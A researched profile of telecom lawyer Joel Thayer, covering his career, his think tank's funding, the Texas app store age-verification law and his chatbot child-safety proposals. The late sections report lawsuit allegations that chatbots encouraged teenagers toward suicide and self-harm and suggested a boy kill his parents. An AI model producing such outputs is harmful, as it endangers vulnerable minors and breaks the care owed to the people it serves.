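# Joel Thayer: career and work in telecom, platform and AI policy

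## Congressional staff, agency and law firm work, and the founding of the Digital Progress Institute (to 2021)

Joel Thayer is an American technology and telecommunications lawyer in Washington, D.C. Since 2021 he has been president of the Digital Progress Institute (DPI), a small nonprofit think tank on technology and telecom policy. His author page at ProMarket, an online publication on competition policy, also lists two fellowships, one in AI and emerging technology at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with President Trump's agenda, and one at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy centre at Vanderbilt University.

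Thayer's biographies list no AI work before 2021. He came to the subject through Google and Meta, which build some of the largest AI models and whose data collection and market power he had already spent years arguing about. In *Testimony of Joel Thayer* (2025), given to a House subcommittee that December, he argued that the big platforms use children's data both to sell advertising and to inform their AI programs.

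Two federal agencies come up throughout his career. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone, broadcast, wireless and broadband networks and decides who may use which radio frequencies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection law across most of the economy and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department.

Telecom law also overlaps with the law of online platforms. Congress passed Section 230, which shields online services from most liability for what their users post, as part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996. In late December 2025, members of both chambers introduced bills to repeal it, according to eco, the German internet industry association.

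Federal preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, is another shared concern. At a Senate hearing on data privacy in July 2025, Thayer argued that preemption matters more the broader a federal privacy statute is, because a broad statute is more likely to conflict with the comprehensive privacy laws that 20 states have passed (*Testimony of Joel Thayer*, 2025). He asked Congress to specify exactly what it was overriding and to leave enforcement powers with state attorneys general. Much of the fight over state AI laws is also about what federal law should override and what it should leave to the states.

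Thayer also works on amicus briefs, legal arguments that someone who is not a party to a case files in it. He has represented such filers before the Supreme Court, according to Fox News' *Joel Thayer*.

### Law school, Congress and the agencies

Most published accounts of Thayer's early career are versions of the same biography. The pages titled *Joel Thayer* from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, the America First Policy Institute and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, share whole sentences. So does his page at the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network, which notes that speakers usually supply their own biographies. All four pages list employers without dates, and none mentions a degree.

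The dates and degrees come from a press release by Marquis Who's Who (2023) announcing Thayer's inclusion in its directory. The release is promotional and mistakenly places an FCC bureau inside one of the bureau's own divisions. Its chronology is detailed and fits the other biographies, but it is a single source, and the information probably came from Thayer.

According to that account, he earned a bachelor's degree in liberal studies, law and communications from California State University, Fullerton, in 2010. He received his law degree in 2015 from American University's Washington College of Law, where he concentrated on communications, intellectual property and administrative law. Administrative law governs how agencies make and enforce rules, and lawyers who practise before the FCC use it daily. In a 2015 student article, he asked whether the FCC could regulate communication by laser.

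Before law school, Thayer worked in 2011 as a legal assistant at a California law firm and, later that year, as a legislative correspondent and staff assistant in the House of Representatives. Both House jobs are entry-level. A legislative correspondent drafts replies to constituents' letters, and a staff assistant answers the phones and runs the front office. Marquis Who's Who does not name the member he worked for. It was probably Mary Bono, a California Republican who left the House in January 2013, since the release dates his other congressional post, a legal fellowship with Lee Terry of Nebraska, to 2013. Terry, also a Republican, succeeded Bono as chair of the House subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade. Thayer testified before the subcommittee in December 2025.

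During law school he worked for telecom trade groups and federal regulators. In 2013 he was a law clerk at the Competitive Carriers Association, which represents smaller wireless carriers, and at the Telecommunications Industry Association, which represents equipment makers. In 2014 he moved to the FCC's Wireline Competition Bureau. His division, Telecommunications Access Policy, handles subsidies for phone and internet service in rural areas, schools and poor households. Later that year he clerked in the offices of Ajit Pai at the FCC and Maureen Ohlhausen at the FTC.

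A law clerk in a commissioner's office is usually a student who stays for a summer or a term and writes research memos on matters coming up for a vote. A judge's clerk, by contrast, is normally a law graduate who spends a year or more researching the law and drafting opinions. Thayer was a year short of his degree in 2014, so his posts were student ones. They would have shown him how a commissioner's office reaches a decision, but would not have given him much say in it.

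The standard biography also gets Pai's title wrong. It has Thayer clerking for "FCC Chairman Ajit Pai", but Pai became chairman only in January 2017. In 2014 he was one of two Republican commissioners on an FCC with a Democratic majority, and Marquis Who's Who refers to the "Office of Commissioner Ajit Pai". The biographies use the title Pai held later, which is common practice in Washington but makes the post sound grander than it was.

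In his last year at law school, Thayer was a student attorney at Rising for Justice, a legal aid group. He represented low-income tenants in Washington's local court in contract disputes with landlords and in cases over housing vouchers.

### Trade association, law firm and private practice

After graduating, he went back to California for a while. He was a litigation clerk at a firm in Indian Wells in 2015, and in 2016 he managed the congressional campaign of Paul Chabot, a Republican. His standard biography omits both jobs.

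He returned to Washington policy work in 2017 as policy counsel at ACT | The App Association. *About ACT* describes the group as a global trade association for small and medium-sized technology companies, including makers of mobile apps and connected devices. A policy counsel at a trade association tells members how proposed rules would affect them and argues their case to agencies and legislators. Thayer worked on antitrust, telecommunications, privacy, cybersecurity and intellectual property, subjects that include most of his later causes. This was his first recorded job that dealt with apps and data as well as networks.

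In 2020 he joined the law firm Phillips Lytle as an associate and stayed about a year. Phillips Lytle's *Telecommunications Media and Technology* lists among the firm's clients wireless and fiber providers, tower companies and data center operators, along with the lenders and funds that finance them. There is no record of which of these clients Thayer served. American Affairs' *Joel Thayer* describes his own practice as covering telecommunications, regulatory and transactional matters, privacy and cybersecurity. According to Fox News, he has also represented clients before the FCC and the FTC and advised technology companies on the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law.

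He then set up his own firm, Thayer PLLC. No biography says when it opened, but he was its principal attorney by May 2023, when Marquis Who's Who reported that he meant to expand it. He told Congress in December 2025 that he was still a practising attorney, so he has been in private practice for at least part of his time running DPI. His client list is not public.

### The Digital Progress Institute

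DPI dates from 2021, and Thayer has been its president since that year, but it is only partly clear who founded it. Silicon Flatirons' *Nicholas Degani*, a biography from a technology policy centre at the University of Colorado, says that Degani, DPI's chief strategist, co-founded it in 2021. A copy of Digital Progress Institute's *Who We Are* lists Kim Keenan, its chief policy officer, as "a founding director". The same page credits Thayer with founding his law firm and Degani with founding a consulting firm, but describes Thayer's role at DPI only as president. None of Thayer's own biographies call him a founder of DPI either. He may well be one, because "co-founded" implies at least one other founder and he has led the institute from its first year.

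The founders set up the institute as a 501(c)(4), the tax code's category for "social welfare" organisations. Many think tanks are 501(c)(3) charities, whose donors can deduct their gifts but which may do only limited lobbying. Donors to a 501(c)(4) get no deduction, but the organisation may lobby without limit in pursuit of its mission. It need not publish its donors' names.

DPI stated that mission in its tax return for 2022, which the nonprofit data site Intellispect reproduces. The institute promotes "a pragmatic, bipartisan approach to the Internet economy", on the view that "smart regulation has its place" while outdated rules hurt the most vulnerable. Its listed goals were

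- broadband for everyone,
- more radio spectrum for 5G,
- action against "actual competitive harms" online,
- consumer privacy,
- a "full stack framework" for governing the internet.

The last item, a full-stack framework, refers to the layers of a network, from cables up to apps, which engineers call a stack. Telecom regulation has traditionally dealt with the lower layers, where the phone and cable companies are. Under a full-stack framework, regulators would look for market power at every layer, including app stores and online platforms. This position was convenient for people with telecom backgrounds because it directs regulators' attention away from the carriers and towards Big Tech. It is also coherent, and it largely explains how a telecom institute came to campaign on app stores. The 2022 mission does not mention AI.

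Thayer has since described DPI's aims in much the same way. He told the Senate in 2025 that privacy for all was "a founding principle of the Institute", and the 2022 return partly supports this, since it includes privacy among DPI's goals. He told the House that the core of DPI's advocacy was consensus on "incremental solutions". In practice that has meant narrow bills on single problems, such as the App Store Accountability Act. Thayer (2025) disclosed in a Harvard law journal that DPI helped to design that bill.

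Degani brought the most government experience. He spent almost fourteen years at the FCC, including four as senior counsel to Pai during Pai's chairmanship and a short period as the agency's top lawyer. He oversaw work on the order that repealed the net neutrality rules and on the auction of the "C-band" frequencies, one of a series of auctions that together raised over $80 billion for the Treasury. He has also been a lawyer for the House Energy and Commerce Committee and clerked for a federal appeals judge. Keenan's background is in civil rights law, and she is a former general counsel of the NAACP, the country's best-known Black civil rights organisation.

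These two and Thayer were the only board members listed in the 2022 return. By 2024 the board had two more members. Grantable's *The Digital Progress Institute*, drawing on that year's return, lists them as Grace Koh and John Howes. Koh is a vice president at Ciena, a maker of network equipment, and previously worked for Nokia, the White House National Economic Council and the Energy and Commerce Committee. Howes works for the Competitive Carriers Association, where Thayer had clerked in 2013, and was an aide to two Democratic members of the House, Marcy Kaptur and John Delaney. The board's membership therefore gives some support to the institute's claim to be bipartisan, but Koh and Howes both work for organisations with a direct stake in spectrum and broadband policy.

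DPI started small. For 2021 it filed the short form of the annual return, which is open only to nonprofits with less than $200,000 in receipts, and in 2022 it had no payroll. It grew quickly after that, according to the returns summarised by Intellispect for 2022, Cause IQ's *The Digital Progress Institute* for 2023 and Grantable for 2024.

| Year | Income | Spending | Assets at year end | Thayer's pay |
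|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $325,000 | $172,037 | $284,502 | $0 |
| 2023 | $1,395,800 | $1,118,951 | $562,367 | $107,027 |
| 2024 | $1,069,920 | $899,302 | $736,002 | $284,450 |

Even at its peak in 2023, DPI had only two employees. Thayer's reported hours rose from 30 a week in 2022 to 40 in 2024, when Degani worked 15 and Keenan one. For most purposes DPI's positions are Thayer's, and its output is largely what he writes, files and says.

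Almost all of DPI's income comes from contributions, and it has published no list of donors. Some names are public because nonprofits that make grants must report who received them. Cause IQ lists $25,000 from the Coalition for App Fairness, $25,000 from MyWireless.org and $20,000 from the Internet Innovation Alliance, a broadband advocacy group, without dates. Kindora's *Mywirelessorg* records two MyWireless.org grants for general support, of $25,000 in 2024 and $40,000 in 2025. It lists Meredith Attwell Baker, a former FCC commissioner who for years ran the wireless carriers' main trade association, as the head of MyWireless.org. The largest known gift is $129,000 from America's Broadband Future in 2024, about 12 percent of DPI's income that year. Siviq's copy of that group's tax return shows the gift but has the names of the group's donors blanked out, so the original source of the money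 is unknown.

The Coalition for App Fairness has the most obvious interest in what DPI later did. Epic Games, Spotify, Match Group and other companies formed it to press for changes in how the dominant app stores treat developers. Its $25,000 shows that companies in a commercial dispute with Apple and Google saw DPI as worth supporting. The sum is too small to suggest that the coalition bought a campaign, and scepticism about platform power was already part of DPI's mission.

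The known grants up to 2024 total at most $224,000, about 8 percent of the $2.79 million DPI took in from 2022 to 2024. Companies and individuals do not have to report their gifts as nonprofits do, so the rest could have come from telecom firms, technology firms, wealthy individuals or a mix of these.

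## Telecom filings, app store age checks and a declined FTC post (2021 to 2025)

In his best-documented telecom work at DPI, Thayer supported more radio spectrum and fewer rules left over from the copper telephone network, two causes that wireless and broadband companies shared.

### Spectrum and old telephone rules

The FCC auctions licences for most commercial radio frequencies, but only while Congress authorises it to. Congress let the general auction authority lapse in March 2023. Carriers kept the frequencies they already had, but few new ones became available. Casper (2025), in *Thayer Passes on FTC Post to Continue DPI's Policy Push*, reported that Thayer had been "consistently" urging Congress to restore the auctions to prevent a shortage of wireless capacity and keep the 5G rollout on schedule. Congress restored them in July 2025 in that year's budget law. The carriers had lobbied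 for the same thing, so it is hard to say whether Thayer made any difference.

In March 2025 the FCC's new chairman, Brendan Carr, opened a proceeding called "Delete, Delete, Delete" and asked the public which rules the agency should repeal. DPI filed two sets of comments in April. In one, it asked the FCC to drop legacy rules tied to the move from copper lines to fiber and internet-based calling. Such rules typically require a carrier to give notice, and sometimes get permission, before it retires an old service. They slow carriers down but protect customers who still depend on a landline. In the other, DPI asked for less paperwork, arguing that regulatory burdens can discourage investment in new networks. Both requests suited the wireless and broadband groups among DPI's known donors.

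### The FTC post

In mid-April 2025 Thayer announced that he was leaving DPI for the FTC, reportedly to become chief of staff to Mark Meador, a Republican commissioner, but he stayed at DPI. A commissioner's chief of staff runs the office and advises on votes, so he would have had far more influence than as a student clerk at the agency in 2014.

About a week later, on 22 April, he said he would stay at DPI after all. He wrote that he had talked to Meador and, "most importantly", to his family. He praised Meador and promised to keep supporting the Trump administration's agenda from outside.

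At the time, the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, were suing over their removal by President Trump in March. Thayer's announcement did not mention this, and Casper could not reach him for comment, so any link between the dispute and his decision to stay is a guess. Staying left him free to campaign, and within eight months he had testified in both chambers of Congress and filed a brief in defence of a Texas law he had helped design.

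### The Senate privacy testimony

On 30 July 2025, Thayer testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The other witnesses included representatives of the software industry and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy advocacy group (Hendrix, 2025, *Transcript*).

Apart from his points about preemption, Thayer's main advice was to keep privacy bills narrow. He cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as a warning, pointing to research that found Google gained share in many web technology markets after the regulation took effect, while other suppliers' shares stayed flat or fell. He reasoned that small companies depend on large platforms to store their data, host their apps and promote their services, so a sweeping privacy law without competition rules can entrench those platforms. The targeted bills he preferred included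 the App Store Accountability Act and the law forcing the sale of TikTok.

He also argued that agencies and state attorneys general get better results than private lawsuits. Apple had settled a nationwide consumer suit over recorded conversations for $95 million, which he put at about nine hours of its profit. Texas's attorney general had won over $1.3 billion from Google for the people of one state. (Thayer gave the figure as $1.345 billion, but the title of the press release he cited has $1.375 billion.) These are only two cases, against different companies over different conduct, so they are weak evidence about private lawsuits in general.

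### How the App Store Accountability Act works

Thayer was arguing for age checks in app stores by December 2023. That month he and Kara Frederick, then at the conservative Heritage Foundation, published "A Way to Protect Kids Online That Passes Constitutional Muster", which the Daily Signal lists on his author page.

The approach would put the duty on Apple and Google because nearly every mobile app reaches its users through one of their stores. In *Amicus Curiae Brief of Bipartisan Technology Scholars*, Jones and Thayer (2025) borrowed Carr's description of app stores as "the single choking point" of the mobile ecosystem. Meg Leta Jones is a Georgetown professor who studies family technology policy. The approach fits DPI's full-stack framework. In a later brief, Thayer cited Supreme Court cases about cable systems.

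The Texas version, Senate Bill 2420, works like this:

1. When someone in Texas opens an account, the app store determines the person's age category by "commercially reasonable" methods. The categories are under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and adult. Adults go through the check too.
2. If the user is a minor, the store links the account to a parent's account.
3. The store gets the parent's consent before the minor downloads an app, buys one or makes a purchase inside one. It has to show the parent the app's age rating and what the app does with personal data. It may not accept one blanket consent for many downloads.
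4. The store passes the user's age category to the app's developer and, for a minor, reports whether the parent consented.
5. The developer assigns the age rating. It also notifies the store before a significant change to the app, such as a new way to spend money in it, so that the parent can reconsider.

The only apps a minor can download without a parent's consent are certain emergency services apps and certain apps for college entrance tests.

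A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice under Texas law, and the state attorney general can enforce penalties of up to $10,000 for each one. A developer that rates its app wrongly is not liable if it applied widely used industry standards consistently and in good faith.

In the Tech Scholars (2026) brief, which he filed at the Supreme Court for himself and Jones, Thayer argued that the relevant violation is enforcing a contract against a minor who agreed to it without a parent's consent. (He acknowledged in a footnote that the law also forbids blanket consents, knowing misrepresentation and improper sharing of data.) On this reading, he wrote, the law does not bar a minor from downloading any app. That helps in a free speech case, since a law that blocks no downloads is hard to call censorship, but it is hard to reconcile with the promise to parents. If Thayer is right, a store that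 let a 12-year-old install an app without asking anyone might face no penalty until somebody tried to hold the child to the terms of service.

### The Texas bill and the lawsuits

DPI's testimony for the Texas bill is dated 31 March 2025, the day opponents also testified to the Senate State Affairs Committee. Casper credited Thayer with developing the bill's legal and policy framework. Thayer later said in the brief with Jones that he "helped develop" it, which is probably the safer description.

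In *Testimony in Opposition*, Cleland (2025) warned the committee on behalf of NetChoice, a trade group for online businesses, that the bill would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. Withrow (2025) also opposed it on behalf of R Street, a free-market think tank, in *R Street testimony opposition to SB 2420*. The Senate passed the bill 30 to 1 on 16 April and a House committee approved it 10 to 1, according to the House Research Organization's *Requiring age verification and parental consent for app store purchases* (2025). Governor Greg Abbott signed it in late May. Utah had passed the first such law that spring, and Louisiana also passed one.

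Senator Mike Lee and Representative John James introduced a federal version in May 2025. It was among the bills before the House subcommittee when Thayer testified there that December.

The Texas law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. In October 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Apple and Google, sued to stop it. So did a student group, Students Engaged in Advancing Texas. The courts then went back and forth:

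| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 December 2025 | Judge Robert Pitman blocks the law before it takes effect |
| Late May 2026 | The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, lets the state enforce it for the time being |
| 4 June 2026 | The same court gives its reasons and extends the permission for the length of the appeal |
| 6 July 2026 | The Supreme Court declines to intervene |
| 4 August 2026 | The Fifth Circuit hears argument on the appeal |

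Cobler and Nguyen (2026) reported in *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect* that the Court gave no explanation, so its refusal does little to show whether the law is constitutional. In an earlier case about a Mississippi age-check law, Justice Brett Kavanaugh had agreed to leave the law in force even though he thought the challengers would probably win eventually. After the August argument, Swift (2026) reported in *US appeals court mulls constitutionality of Texas app store law* that the judges seemed to be considering sending the case back to Pitman. No ruling has been reported since.

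### The free speech dispute

Pitman compared the law to one requiring every bookstore to check each customer's age at the door and requiring a child to get a parent's permission to enter and again to buy a book. He applied strict scrutiny, the test for laws that regulate speech based on its content. Under that test, which few laws pass, a state must use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest.

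Pitman found the Texas law both too broad and too narrow. It covers harmless dictionary and weather apps, yet a child can use a phone's pre-installed browser to find the same material as in a restricted app. He also found parts of the law too vague, including the duty to report "significant changes", according to the National Law Review.

Thayer's reply starts from contract law. Downloading an app means accepting terms of service, and minors have been able to back out of most contracts for centuries. States also require a parent's consent for many particular transactions, and he listed several from Texas, including life insurance and the sale of crafted precious metal. On his account, the law regulates how companies contract with children regardless of an app's content, so it treats a Bible app and TikTok the same way.

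Thayer responded to Pitman's criticism by arguing that a narrower law would have failed too. If Texas had covered only harmful or addictive apps, it would have been choosing apps by their content, and a court would have applied strict scrutiny for that reason. A federal judge in Ohio had blocked a narrower law on roughly those grounds. Thayer called this a Catch-22, since a law would fail whether it was broad or narrow. This seems to me his best point, and Pitman's opinion leaves legislators little room to write a law that avoids both problems.

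The contract argument is weaker than it looks, though, because letting a minor cancel a contract is different from making the seller get a parent's permission first. Shops sell books to children every day without that permission. Thayer also relied on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the 2025 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites. That case concerned material that minors have no right to see, but most of what an app store offers is speech they may see.

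The appeals judges nonetheless took a position close to Thayer's. In the Fifth Circuit's *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas versus Ken Paxton* (2026), they treated app listings as commercial speech at most, so Texas needed only a "reasonable fit" between its aims and its methods. They added that the law might not regulate speech at all. They also thought Pitman was wrong to block enforcement against everyone rather than only against the companies and students who had sued. Their view was preliminary, and one of the three judges, Catharina Haynes, agreed only with the result. Thayer's Supreme Court brief came two weeks later, so it cannot have influenced them.

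In his December 2025 brief to Pitman, Thayer instead based his case for the law on harm to children. Jones and Thayer cited, among many other things, a review of 143 studies covering more than a million adolescents, which linked social media use to symptoms of depression and anxiety. The review found correlations and concerned social media, while the law covers nearly every app. The contract argument explains that breadth better, but it makes the law seem much less urgent.

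### Privacy, parents and money

The privacy objection is that adults have to prove their age too. CCIA (2026) argued that nobody should have to hand over personal data to use the internet, any more than they should have to show ID at a library. Thayer answered that one check at the store spares people a separate check in every app, and that Apple and Google already have much of what they need to do it. A single check is better than many, but it adds a check for adults whose apps would never have asked their age. The law requires stores to collect only the data they need and to encrypt it when they send it.

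The conservative group Patriot Voices told the Supreme Court that the law "unconstitutionally intrudes" on family relationships, according to MediaPost's *App Store Restrictions Violate Parental Rights, Conservative Group Argues* (2026). Thayer maintained that parents could choose to have no restrictions on downloads. His own footnote on blanket consent suggests otherwise, since those parents would still have to approve each app.

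Meta supports age checks in app stores, which would put much of the work on Apple and Google. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Meta was helping to fund the Digital Childhood Alliance, which campaigns for bills requiring such checks. There is no evidence that Meta has given money to DPI, though most of the institute's donors are unknown. Thayer has repeatedly attacked Meta, including in his Senate testimony, where he accused it of unlawfully capturing biometric data.

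ACT, the trade association where Thayer worked from 2017, is on the other side. It supported CCIA's challenge on behalf of small app developers in the trial court (ACT, 2025) and again at the Supreme Court (ACT, 2026). Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of ACT's funding.

At the Supreme Court, Thayer was less open about his stake than he had been in Texas. In the December brief, he disclosed that he had helped develop the law's framework. The Tech Scholars brief presents him and Jones as experts on regulating technology platforms, and its description of his career omits his part in the law. He was also the lawyer for a second brief on the same side, from the Institute for Family Studies (2026).

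### Articles for the press

Thayer also makes these arguments in opinion articles, mostly for conservative and libertarian readers. For his spectrum campaign, Casper pointed to a 31 January 2025 article in *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, on how auctions could relieve the shortage of wireless capacity. In a February 2024 article in *The Daily Signal*, a conservative news site, Thayer accused the big platforms of trying to "have it both ways" on the First Amendment.

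His subjects there go well beyond DPI's mission. He wrote twice in 2025 about illegal Chinese vapes, first on the day of the Texas testimony. That December he urged conservatives to oppose a merger of Netflix and Warner Bros. In his court filings he also lists *The Wall Street Journal*, *Newsweek*, *The Hill* and *National Review* among the places that have published him, but he gives no titles or dates.

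## Chatbots, children and state AI laws (2025 and 2026)

Thayer's earliest known article on AI, *To Fight Fake News, We Must Rein in AI* (Thayer, 2025), is about copyright rather than children. In the article, published in *The Daily Signal* on 25 June 2025, he complained that AI companies were taking news articles without permission or payment. He argued that small conservative outlets such as The Daily Wire and Blaze Media depend on paywalls, so a crawler that gets past the paywall destroys their advantage over larger papers. He wanted AI companies to get permission first, or at least to ask authors to opt in. He called the argument that copyright would make America lose its lead over China "complete hokum", citing Google's, Meta's and Apple's dealings with the Chinese government.

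By December he had moved on to chatbots and children.

### The House testimony

On 2 December 2025 Thayer testified at a House subcommittee hearing on bills to protect children online. Only a short passage of his testimony concerned AI. He told members that chatbots had "already resulted in some child deaths" by encouraging suicide. He said DPI was "all for winning the AI war" but did not believe children should be its casualties.

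His source for the deaths was an NBC News report on a lawsuit by the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. The family blames the chatbot, and Thayer presented that claim as fact although no court had yet ruled on it. The three bills he singled out for praise dealt with app stores, pornography sites and, mainly, social media, although age checks in app stores would also cover chatbot apps.

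He then argued that the First Amendment was less of an obstacle than the industry claimed, citing *TikTok v. Garland*. In that January 2025 decision, the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. According to Thayer, the Court "categorically rejected" the argument that merely regulating an algorithm triggers First Amendment scrutiny. He added that a law regulating a platform avoids First Amendment review altogether if its main justification is unrelated to content.

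Both statements go too far. The justices chose to "assume without deciding" that the First Amendment applied. They then reviewed the law under intermediate scrutiny, an easier test for laws that burden speech without targeting its content, because Congress had a content-neutral reason for it, which was to keep Americans' data from China. They upheld the law on that basis. Thayer later softened the first statement, writing in April 2026 that the Court "appeared skeptical" of TikTok's argument.

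He also quoted Judge Paul Matey's separate opinion in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a 2024 case about a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a dangerous "challenge" to her. Matey accused the industry of smuggling the ideal of a free trade in ideas into "a digital cauldron of illicit loves". He was writing only for himself, in a case about Section 230. The majority let the mother's suit go ahead because TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own speech. That reasoning is awkward for Thayer, who would like courts to doubt that an algorithm's output is speech at all.

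### The chatbot and First Amendment paper

Thayer probably joined AFPI in the four months between his House statement, in which he did not mention AFPI, and his first dated AFPI paper, which appeared on 7 April 2026. AFPI's staff page gives no start date for his fellowship.

In *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026), Thayer challenged the industry's comparison of chatbots to libraries and bookstores. He wrote that a librarian does not encourage a child to fall in love with her and keep it from his parents. He then drew on three cases besides *TikTok*.

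Thayer relied on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the pornography case he had also used in his arguments about app stores. He took from it the principle that a state with the power to regulate something may use the "ordinary and appropriate means" of doing so, which he read to mean that government may restrict online whatever it may restrict offline. He acknowledged that many commentators read the case more narrowly, as a decision about material obscene to minors.

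*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws on how social media companies moderate posts. The majority declined to decide how to treat feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". Thayer inferred that chatbots may get weaker protection, since they mostly respond to users' prompts. The passage leaves room for that argument but does not establish it.

The third case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. Thayer dated the death to February 2025, a year after it happened, and repeated the mistake in August. In an early ruling, the trial judge, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss the suit and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed the company to raise its users' First Amendment rights.

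The best reply to Thayer rests on those rights. At a September 2026 panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Corbin Barthold of NetChoice argued that a language model, like a video camera, is a tool of speech, and that people have a right to receive information even when its source has no rights. Americans may read Aristotle, for example, even though he is dead and has no rights. Barthold put the companies' rights last, saying that they also make expressive choices, such as how firmly a model should contradict a user. FIRE, a free speech group, compares AI to the printing press, which the government can no more regulate than it can regulate the printed words.

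Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took a middle view on the same panel, arguing that some of what developers do is expressive but much of it is not. Her view would allow regulation of how companies design chatbots, including features that keep a lonely child talking. Most of Thayer's rules, however, govern who may use a chatbot and on what terms, the area where users' rights are strongest.

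Thayer tried to weaken those rights by distinguishing chatbots from social media. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court called social media a "modern public square" when it struck down a law that barred registered sex offenders from using it. Thayer wrote that people use social media to debate their neighbours and petition their representatives, whereas a chatbot only answers prompts and is no more a public square than "a child's diary". The difference is real, but the First Amendment also protects reading alone at home, and a state would have trouble defending an ID requirement for private reading or writing in court.

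Thayer advised legislators to avoid rules based on content and proposed four that he thought would survive.

**Accounts.** Users would have to register before using a chatbot. Thayer compared this to the "attractive nuisance" doctrine, which may require a landowner to fence a swimming pool because pools draw children. He cited research that 64 percent of children use chatbots and 30 percent do so daily. He answered the objection that people have a right to read anonymously by saying that the right guards against retaliation and social ostracism, which are not a danger when "your only interaction is with a robot". This is his weakest argument, because people ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and politics, and an account ties those questions to a name in company records that an employer, a spouse or the police may one day see.

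**Age verification.** Thayer expected a court to treat a law covering every chatbot as content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny. He argued that age checks had become much easier since 1997, when the Supreme Court struck down internet decency rules in *Reno v. ACLU* partly because websites could not tell users' ages. OpenAI, for instance, has begun predicting users' ages. He is right that age checks have become easier, and in *Paxton* the Court called them a modest burden. But *Paxton* applies only loosely to chatbots, as it does to app stores, because most of what a chatbot gives minors, including homework help, is speech they are legally allowed to see.

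**Parental oversight.** Thayer quoted Justice Clarence Thomas at length on the founding generation's belief in parents' "absolute authority" over their children. The passage comes from Thomas's dissent in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which Thayer does not mention in the text. The Court voted 7 to 2 to strike down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, and the majority rejected the idea that a state may forbid speech to children unless their parents consent first. Thayer is counting on today's Court to side with Thomas, which it may, but *Brown* is still the law. His list of existing services with parental oversight also includes libraries, the comparison he rejected at the start of the paper.

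**Transparency.** Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising, the government may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services. Thayer suggested that companies publish how many minors they detect, how long those minors stay and how often they type words such as "suicide". He warned that forcing a company to call its own product harmful would invite a stricter legal test. Publishing these figures looks like the legally safest of his proposals. His call for published risk assessments is more vulnerable to challenge, because in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California rule that made online businesses report on the dangers their services posed to children. The court held that the rule compelled businesses to give opinions.

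Thayer also thought that "AI generated" labels were unlikely to violate the First Amendment if they served a substantial government interest. The Babylon Bee, a conservative satire site, has sued New Mexico over a law that the site says requires a disclaimer on AI-generated political satire, according to the Washington Examiner's *Forcing the Babylon Bee to spoil its jokes is just the setup*. Thayer's view probably holds for some kinds of content but not others, because a label that is harmless on a news photograph can ruin a joke.

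### The parental authority framework

Three months later, *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* (Burtell and Thayer, 2026) turned these ideas into a plan for legislation. Matt Burtell is Thayer's colleague at AFPI.

They opened with the case of J.F., an autistic Texas boy whose parents had banned social media at home and blocked apps rated above 12+. Apple's store rated Character.AI 12+, and he downloaded it at 15 without their knowledge. His mother alleges in her lawsuit that its chatbots encouraged him to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents would be a justified response to limits on his phone time. The two authors also pointed out that in the Raine case, OpenAI's systems flagged more than 300 of Adam's messages as self-harm content but, according to the complaint, never stopped a conversation or alerted his parents.

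This is a better argument than the one Thayer gave Congress in December because it identifies something the company knew and the parents did not. It still relies heavily on allegations by the families' lawyers. The authors often note this but also write that the transcripts "clearly demonstrate" AI's active role in destroying children's lives.

The plan would cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as well as companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika. It has five provisions:

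1. Companies would publish child safety disclosures every quarter. They would report the risks they had found, how often minors met them, what safeguards existed and how well those worked, including how often they missed a case.
2. A minor's account would link by default to a parent's "custodial" account. The parent could choose anything from weekly summaries to real-time alerts, set content limits, and learn how long the child spent on the service and whether certain words came up.
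3. If a child died, the parents could recover the conversation history without having to sue for it.
4. App stores would pass on the child's age under the App Store Accountability Act, so that chatbot companies would not need a separate system of age checks.
5. Employees who reported unsafe practices or broken child safety commitments to federal or state authorities would have protection from retaliation.

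The disclosures have the most practical support. In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate that about 1.2 million people a week expressed suicidal intent to ChatGPT. The company did not say how many were minors, but the estimate shows that a company can collect data on users' suicidal intent.

The default link to a parent is the largest change. OpenAI had offered parental controls since September 2025, but families had to set them up. Burtell and Thayer would let parents decide how closely to watch their children, but do not discuss children who have reason to fear a parent. Thayer went further in *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI* (August 2026), writing that parents must have "full supervision and authority" over a child's conversations with AI. He called the objection that this infantilises teenagers "not serious".

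The fourth provision ties the plan to the law Thayer had helped design. It would have helped J.F.'s parents, because the app store would have had to ask them before the download, whatever the app's rating. But people can also use ChatGPT and Character.AI in a web browser, without an app store. Judge Pitman had found a similar gap in the Texas law.

The exemptions also create a legal problem. Burtell and Thayer would exempt business software, services that verifiably exclude minors, and small developers below an unspecified user threshold. In April, Thayer had argued for an easier constitutional test by assuming that the law would cover all chatbots. He had also warned that limiting a law to some platforms could affect how strictly a court reviewed it. The user threshold might also exempt small companion apps with weak safeguards.

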